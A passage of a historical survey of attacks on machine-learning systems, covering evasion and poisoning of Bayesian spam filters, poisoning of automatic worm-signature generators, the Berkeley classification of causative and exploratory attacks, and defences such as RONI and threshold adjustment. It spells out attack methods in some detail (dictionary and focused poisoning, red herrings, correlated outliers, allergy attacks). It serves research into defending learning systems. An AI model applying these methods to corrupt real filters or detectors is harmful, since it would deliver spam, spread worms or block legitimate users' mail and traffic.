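| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later summarised the experiment as showing that 100 random words or 50 common ones would beat SpamBayes. With those numbers of words, SpamBayes classified nearly all the messages as unsure. It took 100 common words to get most of them classified as ham.

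Wittel and Wu then added the original short spam, without padding, to SpamBayes' training data. This helped a little, but 735 of the 1,000 messages padded with 100 common words still passed as ham. They did not retrain the filter on the padded messages, so their experiment measured only evasion. They listed the effect of such retraining on false positives as a question for later research.

The SpamBayes developers were surprised by the result and criticised the test on their mailing list, in a thread called *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Pitt (2004) noted that the short spam had lost almost all of its headers, including those that mail servers add in transit, which SpamBayes uses as evidence. He also expected common words to become neutral or even spammy in a filter that kept training on padded spam. Meyer (2004) objected to using spam from one collection and ham from another,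 since a filter trained that way may learn to tell the collections apart. He also objected to removing spammy words from the list of common English words and to what appeared to be training on every message.

The missing headers probably made the attack easier, but CRM114 still classified the same message as spam without them. It used sequences of words as well as single words, which could explain the difference. Wittel and Wu had also trained CRM114 only on messages it had misclassified, as its documentation recommended, but trained SpamBayes on all 6,000 messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the filters themselves.

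### Good words and retraining

Daniel Lowd of the University of Washington and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research had much better data for *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, presented in 2005. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by volunteers who used Microsoft's Hotmail service. One filter was Bayesian. The other used maximum entropy, which chooses the weights of all the words together so that they best separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors. When set to block 5%, the filters were more vulnerable.

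Both filters give every word a weight and block a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Lowd and Meek calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words did not help, because on average they made a message look more like spam. Common English words did help, but the spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them, depending on the source and the filter. The best passive method chose words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam. It took 112 words from 1987 Reuters news articles to get half of the blocked spam past the Bayesian filter, and 149 words from online discussion groups to do the same with the other filter.

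Lowd and Meek found that a spammer could pick useful innocent words from old news articles without knowing anything about the recipient, which went against Graham's 2002 view. However, the filters they tested served all users at once, so they could not learn each person's vocabulary as Graham's did. A year later, Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) described a way to evade a personal filter, also by using words likely to be ham for most people. The attack worked because POPFile scored every word in a message instead of only the most telling ones.

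Following Graham-Cumming, Lowd and Meek explained the result for dictionary words by saying that most email was by then spam and much of it contained random words, so a random word had become a sign of spam. If so, spammers had changed the word counts in a filter trained on real mail, which is how poisoning works. There is no sign that the spammers meant to do this, and Lowd and Meek did not measure whether it caused the filters to block more legitimate mail.

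A spammer who could test messages against the filter needed far fewer words. Lowd and Meek began with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changed one word at a time until they had two messages that differed by a single word, one barely blocked and the other barely accepted. They then added each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message, and counted the word as good if the filter accepted the result. This took about 3,100 test messages, and 59 of the words it found were enough against the Bayesian filter. A longer procedure that ranked the good words reduced the number to 29, but took about 62,000 tests. Nine words were enough against the maximum-entropy filter.

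All of these attacks were evasion, but Lowd and Meek also studied retraining. They took 5,000 recent messages and added good words to each spam among them, one at a time, until it passed the filter or they had added 100 words. Then they added the altered messages to the training data, correctly labelled, with extra copies to give them more weight. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of spam that the Bayesian filter blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list, and the amount that the maximum-entropy filter blocked by over 99%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much attacked spam as they had blocked of ordinary spam before.

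This was good news about evasion, though Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary. For the retrained filters, they reported only the amount of spam blocked, not the number of legitimate messages lost. Elsewhere in the paper, they adjusted the filters' thresholds to keep false positives at 10%. If they did so again after retraining, any harm to legitimate mail would have reduced the amount of spam blocked, which barely fell. They do not say that they did, so the experiment leaves open whether the padding had poisoned the filters.

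In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the filter anticipates the spammer's best changes to a message and adjusts for them. This defence against evasion assumed that the spammer knew everything about the original filter but nothing about the adjustment. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn what he needed by sending test messages.

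### Vendors' claims and Graham-Cumming's verdict

Companies that sold spam filters made conflicting claims about whether Bayesian poisoning worked. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) collected several of them. Postini claimed that innocent words could get spam past a filter and cause false positives when users corrected the filter's mistakes. The chief scientist of Cloudmark described how a Bayesian filter would accept spam that contained words from a list of legitimate ones. Process Software maintained that attempts to poison Bayesian databases had "little (if any) success". Graham-Cumming noted that Postini and Cloudmark sold filters that were not Bayesian, while Process Software's and Graham's were.

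The pattern is suggestive, but the companies did not all make the same claim. Cloudmark's was about evasion, and only Postini's clearly included poisoning. Graham-Cumming also had interests of his own. He had written a Bayesian filter, and *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) identifies him as research director of the anti-spam group at Sophos.

Graham-Cumming divided the published attacks by their aim. Type I attacks try to get spam delivered, and type II attacks try to cause false positives. This division differs from the one between evasion and poisoning, because an attack can also poison a filter to get spam delivered, as his own new one did.

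The attack made words common in spam count for less as evidence of spam. A Bayesian filter typically scores a word by the share of spam that contains it. If "mortgage" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams, its share is 20%. After 9,000 more spams without it, the share is 2%, and the word counts for much less. Graham-Cumming therefore sent his filter messages with a single made-up word in the body, such as "HLAHEJGE", under headers copied from real spam. The headers ensured that the filter classified each message as spam, and because he had set it to train on everything, it automatically added the message to its training data.

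He tested the filter on 10,075 messages of his own, 3,417 of them spam. Before the attack, it caught 99.80% of the spam. He repeated the test with 10 one-word messages for every real spam, then 20, and so on up to 100, when the filter caught just under 97%. At that level, the attacker had sent 341,700 messages to get 101 spams delivered, or about 3,400 for each. The filter had also become slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. A user could defeat the attack by deleting rare words from the filter's database or by not training on every message. A spammer would have no reason to attempt the attack, but it showed that someone could poison a filter with messages that it classified correctly.

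Graham-Cumming concluded that Bayesian poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and that research should continue so that defenders would find new attacks before spammers did. He recommended denying spammers any feedback and retraining filters regularly. This was reasonable advice against evasion, and Lowd and Meek's experiment supported it. But he overstated the experiment's results when he wrote that retraining prevented all the types of attack even when the new training data had been poisoned. Lowd and Meek had retrained only against the attacks that used feedback.

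His verdict on poisoning itself depended on two laboratory experiments with extreme conditions. Stern and colleagues had padded every spam in the training data, and Graham-Cumming had sent up to 100 fake messages for each real one. Neither experiment tested how much damage a spammer could do with a small share of a filter's training mail.

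## Attacks on worm detectors and the first classification of attacks, 2005 to 2007

Like spam filters, some worm detectors learned from material attackers had sent. A worm is a program that spreads by itself, using a flaw in server software to take over one machine and then attacking others from there. Intrusion detectors block known worms by searching network traffic for signatures, which are byte patterns that occur in the worm but rarely in ordinary requests. In the early 2000s, experts wrote signatures by hand, usually hours or days after a worm appeared. To produce signatures faster, researchers built systems that learned them automatically. In 2006, three groups published ways for attackers to corrupt what these systems learned.

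### How a worm detector learns

*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) was one of the early systems. A worm searching for victims scans the network and tries many unused addresses, so once a machine has tried more than a set number of them, Autograph treats whatever that machine then sends to working addresses as suspicious. It looks for a string of bytes that the suspicious flows have in common (a flow is the content of one connection) and uses that string as the signature.

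A single string is not enough to detect a polymorphic worm, which encrypts its code differently for each victim. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song pointed out that even such a worm has parts it cannot change. It must contain the text that leads the server to the flawed code, and usually an address that redirects the server to the worm's own code. For one attack on the Apache web server, the fixed parts were pieces of a normal web request, such as "GET" and "Host:", and two bytes of the address. Each of these also appears in harmless traffic, but harmless requests seldom contain all of them.

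Polygraph sorts traffic into a suspicious pool and an innocuous pool, which it uses as training data labelled "worm" and "not worm". It can learn three kinds of rule from them. A conjunction rule blocks a flow that contains every string common to all the suspicious flows. A token-subsequence rule also requires the strings to appear in a fixed order. A Bayes rule scores strings much as a Bayesian spam filter scores words, and blocks a flow if its combined score exceeds a threshold. For the Apache worm, the conjunction rule wrongly matched 0.0024% of ordinary requests, the token-subsequence rule 0.0008% and the Bayes rule 0.008%. None of the rules missed a copy of the worm, and three samples were enough to learn from.

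The worm's author writes every worm in the suspicious pool and can try to get other traffic into either pool. Newsome and colleagues discussed several ways an attacker could use this to mislead Polygraph, including the "red herring" attack explained below, but thought that the Bayes rule or frequent relearning would cope with them.

### Fake worms as noise

Sorting traffic is error-prone, so Newsome and colleagues designed Polygraph to tolerate ordinary requests in the suspicious pool. In their tests, its rules still caught the worm when such requests made up 80% of the pool. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) replaced this accidental noise with noise designed to mislead the detector. Their worm sends each victim a real attack and a harmless fake that resembles it. A detector that classifies traffic by its source,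 as Autograph does, puts both in the suspicious pool because both come from the same scanning machine.

The fakes exploit the way Polygraph separates worms from noise. Polygraph starts with each suspicious flow in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared strings are rarest in innocuous traffic. Two copies of the worm should merge early, since they share the redirecting address. But each fake shares random strings with just one copy of the worm, and these strings are even rarer. Polygraph therefore groups each copy with its fake and learns a rule based on strings that no other copy contains, so the rule will not catch the next copy.

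A different attack misleads the Bayes rule by making ordinary requests score higher than the worm. Perdisci and colleagues looked for strings found in 5% to 20% of normal web traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", and cut them into overlapping pieces. That string has six nine-character pieces, including "Firefox/0", "irefox/0." and "refox/0.1". They scattered the pieces through the fakes, so Polygraph learned each piece as a separate sign of a worm. A normal request from that version of the Firefox browser contains all six pieces and gets a score for each. In one test with a single fake per worm, any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocked at least 11.74% of the innocuous pool.

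Polygraph's software was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They then measured how often the attack defeated all three kinds of rule at once, using two different pairs of common strings:

| Strings cut up for the fakes | Runs | One fake per worm (50% noise) | Two fakes per worm (67% noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forwarded-For", "Modified-Since" | 45 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
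| "Cache-Control", "Range: bytes" | 20 | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% noise could stop Polygraph from finding a useful signature most of the time. That holds for most of the rules used alone, but not when all three are tried and the best is kept, as Newsome and colleagues had recommended. Deliberate noise still did serious damage at levels well below the 80% of ordinary noise that Polygraph had tolerated, which fits the gap Kearns and Li had found in theory between malicious and random errors.

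### Poisoning with correct labels

The fakes work only if the detector mistakes them for worms. A more careful detector could run each request on a monitored server and label it a worm only if it took control of the program. This is slow, but it would keep the fakes out of the suspicious pool. But *Paragraph*, a 2006 paper by Newsome, Karp and Song, showed that an attacker could mislead Polygraph even if every label was correct. Researchers later used the same idea against neural networks, in what they called "clean-label" attacks.

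Their red herring attack targets the conjunction rule. Suppose a worm needs only "GET" and a particular address to work, and its author adds three meaningless strings, "k7", "q2" and "z9". The detector cannot tell which of the five strings the worm needs, so its rule requires all of them. The author then leaves out one meaningless string at a time:

| Strings in the copies now spreading | Rule after the detector has seen one of them |
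|---|---|
| GET, address, k7, q2, z9 | GET and address and k7 and q2 and z9 |
| GET, address, q2, z9 | GET and address and q2 and z9 |
| GET, address, z9 | GET and address and z9 |
| GET, address | GET and address |

The copies in each row get past the rule in the row above, because that rule requires a string they no longer contain. They spread until the detector catches a sample and relearns. Every sample is a real worm with the right label, and the detector is wrong only about which of the worm's features matter.

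Newsome and colleagues calculated how far a worm with 400 red herrings would spread. They assumed a million vulnerable machines, a detector that monitors a thousand addresses, and a worm that picks its targets at random. The worm then reaches about a thousand vulnerable machines, or 0.1% of them, for each sample the detector collects. They also assumed that the detector needs five samples if the worm has no red herrings, and by then the worm has infected 4,990 machines. With the red herrings, the detector needs 400 samples, and by then the worm has infected 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%, of the vulnerable machines, which is 330,000.

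This estimate assumes that every machine receives each new rule instantly, which favours the defender. It also assumes that the attacker knows at once when the rule has changed. A second version of the attack doesn't need that knowledge. Each copy of the worm includes each of α meaningless strings with probability p. A given string appears in all of the first s samples with probability pˢ, so on average about α·pˢ strings end up in the rule by chance. A new copy escapes unless it contains all of them, which gives an escape rate of

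F(s) = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

With α = 400 and p = 0.995, about 242 meaningless strings remain in the rule after 100 samples, and 70% of new copies escape it. Newsome and colleagues built such worms from a real attack on a small web server, and the escape rates they measured matched the formula. This version infected 305,000 machines in the spreading model with p = 0.999.

Hamsa, a newer system, resisted better. It stopped adding strings to a rule once the rule caused few enough false positives, and with the same settings only 5% of copies escaped it. But Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved limits on how quickly any system that extracts shared patterns can find the right signature when an adversary is misleading it.

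Red herrings do not defeat Polygraph's Bayes rule, because a flow can exceed the threshold without containing every string. Newsome and colleagues devised the "correlated outlier" attack for this rule. The attacker picks strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate requests and puts only a few of them in each copy of the worm.

Suppose ten strings occur together in 5% of ordinary requests and nowhere else, and each copy of the worm contains three of them at random. Each string then appears in 30% of worms and 5% of ordinary requests, so it multiplies a flow's score by 6. An ordinary request with all ten scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm scores 6³ = 216 for its three strings. If its redirecting address occurs in 0.008% of ordinary requests, as in the Polygraph tests, the address multiplies that score by 12,500, to 2.7 million. Even with more samples, the operator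 has to choose between blocking 5% of legitimate requests and missing every copy of the worm.

The attacker has to guess which strings are common enough in the innocuous pool, but he can also plant them there. In 2005, Newsome and colleagues had suggested filling the pool with traffic about a month old, so that someone writing a new worm would have had no time to add misleading examples. They now pointed out that a patient attacker could send harmless requests containing his chosen strings before he had found a flaw to exploit, then build the worm around those strings.

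They noted that the correlated outlier attack would also work on spam filters. If spam contained words typical of job offers, a filter trained on it might block a real offer, and a user who foresaw this might hesitate to mark the message as spam. They also wrote that there had been little research on attackers who design their own samples to keep a classifier from learning properly. One example was the Dalhousie experiment on padded spam two years earlier.

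### Making the detector block legitimate traffic

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) described an attack that makes a detector produce signatures for legitimate traffic, much as an allergy makes the body react to something harmless. Its whole aim is to get legitimate requests blocked, which is only one of two outcomes that suit the attacker in the correlated outlier attack. According to a blogger's summary, *Paper 4* (2007), the allergy attack exploits the fact that many systems use one method to decide that traffic is suspicious and another to extract the signature.

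Autograph treats traffic as suspicious if its sender has been scanning, but takes the signature from the traffic's content. An attacker without a worm could scan a few unused addresses and then repeatedly request a popular page from a website. These requests all contain the page's URL, and a detector that turned the URL into a signature would block everyone who tried to read the page.

An obvious defence is to compare each new signature with a collection of normal traffic and reject it if it matches too much. In a second paper, in 2007, Chung and Mok argued that this fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and presented two further attacks that such a check cannot stop. One weakness of the defence is that any collection is a sample of past traffic, so it cannot contain the address of a page that does not exist yet, and it may contain few requests for a page that matters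 greatly to a small number of people.

All these results came from analysis, simulation or laboratory tests. Newsome and colleagues noted in 2006 that no automatic system for generating worm signatures was yet widely deployed, so worm authors had little reason to attack one. Spam filters, by contrast, were already learning from attackers' messages every day.

### The Berkeley classification

In March 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a classification of attacks on learning systems in general, with spam filters and intrusion detectors as their leading examples. They belonged to the Berkeley group that later attacked SpamBayes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended the classification and described the 2006 version as preliminary. It asks three things about an attack:

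- **Influence.** A causative attack influences the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the finished system already makes.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted. An availability attack gets good inputs rejected, so that the system interferes with normal use.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack is aimed at a particular input, and an indiscriminate one at a broad class of inputs.

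The answers are independent of one another, which gives eight classes. Four of them are causative, and Barreno and colleagues illustrated these with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter:

| Causative attack | What the spammer does |
|---|---|
| Integrity, targeted | Sends harmless messages built from the words of one planned advertisement, so that the filter will accept it |
| Integrity, indiscriminate | Does the same for an advertisement with many variants, any of which will serve |
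| Availability, targeted | Sends spam containing the words of one expected message, so that the filter will block it |
| Availability, indiscriminate | Sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter will block much of the user's legitimate mail |

One example of an integrity attack rearranges the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words appear can't distinguish the two. If the user accepts the second message as legitimate and the filter learns from it, the first becomes more likely to get through. The spammer has to make sure the filter retrains before he sends the advertisement, and the attack may fail for words as strongly associated with spam as "Viagra".

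The classification clears up some of the confusion in the dispute over Bayesian poisoning. Graham-Cumming's two types correspond to integrity and availability attacks, either of which can be causative or exploratory. The Dalhousie attack and Graham-Cumming's attack with one-word messages were both causative and indiscriminate, but the first was aimed at availability and the second at integrity.

Attacks on worm detectors fit the same scheme. Red herrings are a causative attack on integrity, and allergy attacks are a causative attack on availability. The correlated outlier attack can be either, because the operator's choice of threshold determines whether the detector lets worms in or blocks legitimate requests.

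Until then, most researchers had treated these attacks as faults in a particular kind of software. Barreno and colleagues traced them to an assumption that many learning methods share: that the training examples and the inputs the system will face later come from the same source in the same proportions. An attacker who controls part of either can break that assumption. Barreno and colleagues modelled each attack as a game between attacker and defender. In an exploratory attack, the defender trains the system first and the attacker then chooses his inputs. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses data before the defender trains the system. Anyone assessing a new system could therefore begin by asking how much of its training data an attacker could control, whether he could choose the labels, and which mistakes would benefit him.

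Newsome and colleagues, who described their work and the Berkeley group's as independent and concurrent, also treated worm detection and spam filtering as one learning problem with a "malicious teacher". They noted that the Berkeley paper had analysed only a hypothetical detector of unusual data, whereas they had attacked published systems. Kearns and Li had a general theory of malicious examples much earlier, but it did not distinguish between attackers with different aims.

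Barreno (2008) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, that the group also used their classification to find kinds of attack that had received little attention. This led them to try corrupting SpamBayes's training data so that the filter would block legitimate mail.

### How "poisoning" became the usual word

Spam-filter users were writing about "poisoning" by 2003, but often meant evasion. In research on worm detectors, the word referred to training data from the start. The 2005 Polygraph paper has a passage on "innocuous pool poisoning", and the 2006 paper by the same three researchers adds "suspicious pool poisoning". Newsome and colleagues used both terms only for slipping samples into a pool, not for red herrings, which people today would also call poisoning. Perdisci and colleagues wrote of "noise injection" and of polluting the data.

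The Berkeley group preferred the term "causative", which they still used in their 2010 article, though in 2008 they also used "contamination". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues based on a talk from the same year, again classified attacks and described adversarial machine learning as an emerging field.

By 2012, "poisoning" had its present general meaning. That year, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, on a widely used type of classifier. They also applied the word to earlier studies, including the 2006 Berkeley paper. Nelson had co-written the Berkeley paper, so the vocabulary changed partly within the group that had coined "causative".

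## The Berkeley experiment on SpamBayes, 2008

In April 2008, Nelson and eight colleagues at Berkeley reported how much damage an attacker could do with a small share of a spam filter's training mail, a question that earlier experiments had left open. They chose SpamBayes because it relied entirely on learning and had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. They found that an attacker who supplied 1% of its training mail could make it useless to most people. BogoFilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin use the same method, so they may be vulnerable too, although SpamAssassin also has hand-written rules that would limit the damage.

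The imagined victim is an organisation that filters all its users' mail with SpamBayes and retrains the filter every week or so. Under the contamination assumption, the attacker controls the bodies of his messages but not the headers, and the organisation trains the filter on these messages as spam. This limit helps the defender, because SpamBayes scores words in headers too. The experiment also assumes that nobody removes the attack messages, and Barreno doubted that any but the most sophisticated user could tell which spam might damage the filter.

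Nelson and colleagues devised the dictionary attack for a spammer who wants to make the filter so unreliable that people switch it off and see his advertisements. Every attack message contains a huge list of words. The focused attack suits a company that wants the filter to hide a rival's bid for a contract. Its messages contain words likely to appear in the bid, such as the rival's name and the names of its products and staff. Under the 2006 classification, both are causative attacks on availability, but the dictionary attack is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted.

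### Why the attacker adds every word he can

Suppose the attacker wants the next legitimate message to get as high a spam score as possible, and has some idea how likely each word is to appear in it. Adding a word to his attack message changes only that word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Each added word therefore helps him if it appears in the next message, and otherwise only makes the attack message longer.

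An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail would do best to include every possible word. Nobody can send such a message, but a dictionary of the victim's language is a fair substitute. If the attacker knows exactly what the target message will contain, he needs to include only the words in that message. Most attackers would know something in between, such as the jargon of the victim's trade.

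The argument is slightly oversimplified. In his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) wrote only that extra words "generally" help. SpamBayes uses at most 150 words from a message, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. A change in one word's score can therefore change which words count, which occasionally moves the message's score the wrong way.

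The correction for rare words can also work against the attacker when spam greatly outnumbers ham. In a filter trained on 45,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that occurs in one ham message and no spam has a smoothed score of 0.25. One attack message containing the word raises its raw score only from 0 to 0.10, but the filter now gives the raw score more weight, so the smoothed score falls to 0.23. A second attack message raises it to 0.26, so the effect hardly matters for an attacker who sends a hundred messages.

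### What a hundred messages do to a word's score

A filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker then sends 100 messages that each contain every word, and the user trains on them as spam. There are now 5,100 spam messages, and every word occurs in at least 100 of them, or 1.96%. A word that occurs in 5 ham messages occurs in 0.1% of the ham, so its raw score becomes

1.96 / (1.96 + 0.1) = 0.95

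The same calculation for two more common words gives very different results:

| Messages containing the word before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ham, no spam | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50 ham, no spam | 0 | 0.66 |
| 2,500 ham, 500 spam | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The attack barely affects a word that occurs in half of all legitimate mail, because a hundred extra messages are few compared with the thousands the filter has already counted. The damage comes through rarer words. A word that had never occurred in spam becomes evidence of spam if it occurs in no more than 65 of the 5,000 legitimate messages. If it occurs in 66 to 98, its score ends above 0.5 but below 0.6, the level at which SpamBayes starts counting a word as evidence of spam. Nelson pointed out that the words whose scores are easiest to change are also the least likely to appear in the next message. An attacker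 who sends a whole dictionary doesn't have to choose between rare words and common ones.

This explains why so few messages were enough, while the Dalhousie attack, which used only common words, needed every spammer to take part. It also weakens the protection that Graham expected from a person's private vocabulary. An attacker who can send a whole dictionary doesn't need to know which unusual words a victim uses, though a dictionary will miss most names.

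### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues used a public collection of email prepared for the Text Retrieval Conference in 2005. It has 92,189 messages, 39,399 of them ham and 52,790 spam. Its creators started with the mail of the energy company Enron, which had become public as evidence in court, and added spam, taking care that nothing obvious would distinguish it from the rest. In the main experiment, the researchers drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and divided them into ten parts. They tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine, with and without attack messages.

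They tried a spelling dictionary called Aspell and a list of the most frequent words in posts to Usenet, a network of discussion groups. They also simulated the ideal attack, with every possible token in every message. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, the Usenet attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson later gave figures for all the word lists, including a shorter one:

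| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified at 1% control |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 words from Aspell | 18% |

The Usenet lists did better because they include slang and common misspellings. Only about 16,100 of the Aspell words occur in the collection of mail, compared with about 26,600 of the 90,000 Usenet words. The size of the inbox and the proportion of spam in it made little difference.

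"Misclassified" messages include legitimate mail marked as unsure, which Nelson and colleagues considered almost as bad as legitimate mail marked as spam. In a later test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, SpamBayes marked 2.5% of legitimate mail as unsure and almost none as spam before the attack. After the 1% Usenet attack, it marked 29% as unsure and 24% as spam.

The filter also caught more spam in that test, correctly marking 99% of it after the attack, up from 80% before. Like the Dalhousie attack, the dictionary attack therefore delivers no advertisements by itself. A spammer profits only if users respond by abandoning the filter or searching their spam folders for lost mail. That is plausible when half of their legitimate mail goes astray, but the experiment did not test how users respond.

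Most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns, particularly how readily it changes the scores of words it has rarely seen. Kearns and Li's theorem does not imply losses this large. The attack messages were about 2% of the spam examples, and with that share of malicious examples, the theorem shows only that no learner can guarantee an error rate below about 2%.

### How small is 1%?

Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that when their attacks made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, and the Aspell attack about 7 times as many. An operator who looked at message length would notice such long messages at once.

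Nelson replied in his dissertation that filtering out long messages would not solve the problem. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens, but its creators had removed many attachments, so real mail may be longer. An attacker could also split the dictionary across several shorter messages.

However, splitting the word list means sending many more messages. If the filter did not train on messages with more than 5,000 words, the attacker would have to send about 2,000 messages to get every Aspell word into 100 of them. That is a sixth of the training mail instead of 1%. The effect would also be slightly weaker, because the extra messages would reduce the share of spam that contains each word. With the shorter Usenet list, which did slightly more damage than Aspell, the attacker would need about 500 messages, or 5% of the training mail. A spammer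 who sends millions of messages might manage either, but 1% is enough only if the filter trains on messages that contain the whole word list.

### The focused attack

A focused attack avoids this difficulty because its messages can be about as long as ordinary mail. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random and tried to make SpamBayes misclassify each one, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. They gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. In another test, with 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it changed the classification of 32%.

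Twenty targets is a small sample, and it is unclear how many attack messages produced the 60% figure. Nelson and colleagues report 300 messages, or 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. If the percentage is right, they used 800 messages. Barreno, whose dissertation appeared a month later, repeated "300" and "16%" for an inbox of 10,000, where 300 would be 3%. One of these numbers must be wrong, but whichever it is, the attack needed a much larger share of the mail than the dictionary attack's 1%.

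Nelson reported that in later runs, 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 caused SpamBayes to misclassify the target more than 90% of the time. The original attack had succeeded 32% of the time with about twice that share of the training mail. Nelson had made two changes. The attacker now knew exactly half of the words in every target, a proportion that had previously varied by chance, and every target had more than 100 tokens. He thought these changes represented the attack more accurately. Excluding short messages narrows the result, although a contract bid is unlikely to be short.

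The attack can work even if it misses many of the target's words, because it raises the scores of the words it includes far more than it lowers the scores of the others. Those other scores fall slightly because each attack message adds to the total number of spam messages but not to the number containing the missed words. In the example with 5,000 messages of each kind, the score of a word found in 500 spam and 500 ham messages would fall from 0.5 to 0.495 after 100 attack messages that left it out.

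### When the user trains on attack mail as ham

Nelson and colleagues thought the rule that attack mail always counts as spam restricted the attacker. In his dissertation, Nelson dropped the rule and tested an attack he called pseudospam, which put the text of legitimate messages under the headers of a particular spam. These messages contain no advertising, so a user might not bother to mark them as spam, and the filter may then learn that those headers indicate legitimate mail. False "not spam" reports at large mail services also rely on attack mail being labeled as legitimate.

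SpamBayes normally missed about 10% of the spam with such headers. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training mail, the filter missed more than 80%, counting messages it marked as unsure. Other mail was hardly affected. If the user recognized the pseudospam and trained the filter on it as spam, the share of ordinary spam that the filter missed or marked unsure still rose to nearly 15%. Nelson found the pseudospam attack less convincing than the dictionary and focused attacks because it depends on users mislabeling the messages.

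### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Before adding a message to the training data, the defender trains one filter without it and another with it, then compares how well they classify messages whose labels he knows. If the new message causes many more mistakes, he leaves it out.

In the 2008 test, each small filter learned from 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the researchers averaged the results over five random samples. Adding one dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spams. However, the gap was not wide, and with only 20 training messages, even messages that weren't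 attacks could greatly reduce accuracy.

Nelson's larger test used 100 messages to train each filter and 100 to test it. He rejected a candidate message if its effect on the filter was more than three standard deviations worse than the median for ordinary messages. Every dictionary message was more than five standard deviations worse. The defence also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, and the share of legitimate messages that the final filter classified correctly fell by two or three points, to 95%. But the filter caught 87% of spam instead of 80%, perhaps because some ordinary spam resembles an attack.

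RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It can detect only harm to the messages it tests, and a focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet. Nelson tried 35 such attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack mail making up 1% of the training data:

| Share of the target's words known | Targets still classified as ham, without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
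| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI did slightly better against well-informed attackers because their messages shared more words with the test mail, but it removed only a quarter of an attacker's messages even when he knew every word of the message he wanted to block. An operator who knew which messages were most important could add similar ones to the test set, but he would have to guess which messages an attacker wanted to block.

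The method also requires training several filters for every new message, and it may slow learning, because a new kind of spam can look harmful when it first appears. The starting collection must be mostly clean, because if the filter already misclassifies most legitimate mail, one more dictionary message will make little difference and will pass the test. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes retraining a clean filter from training a new one on data that already contains unidentified attack messages, and claims the first known defence that works in the second situation.

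### Moving the thresholds

The other defence leaves the attack messages in the training data and changes the cut-off scores SpamBayes uses to label a message ham or spam. If an attack raises the scores of all mail, spam may still score higher than ham, so new cut-offs could separate them.

Nelson and colleagues chose these thresholds by training a filter on half of the training mail and scoring the other half. Any single threshold produces two kinds of mistake, spam that scores below it and ham that scores above it. They set the lower threshold where spam made up 5% of the mistakes and the upper one where it made up 95%, and also tried 10% and 90%. The filter labeled messages between the two thresholds "unsure".

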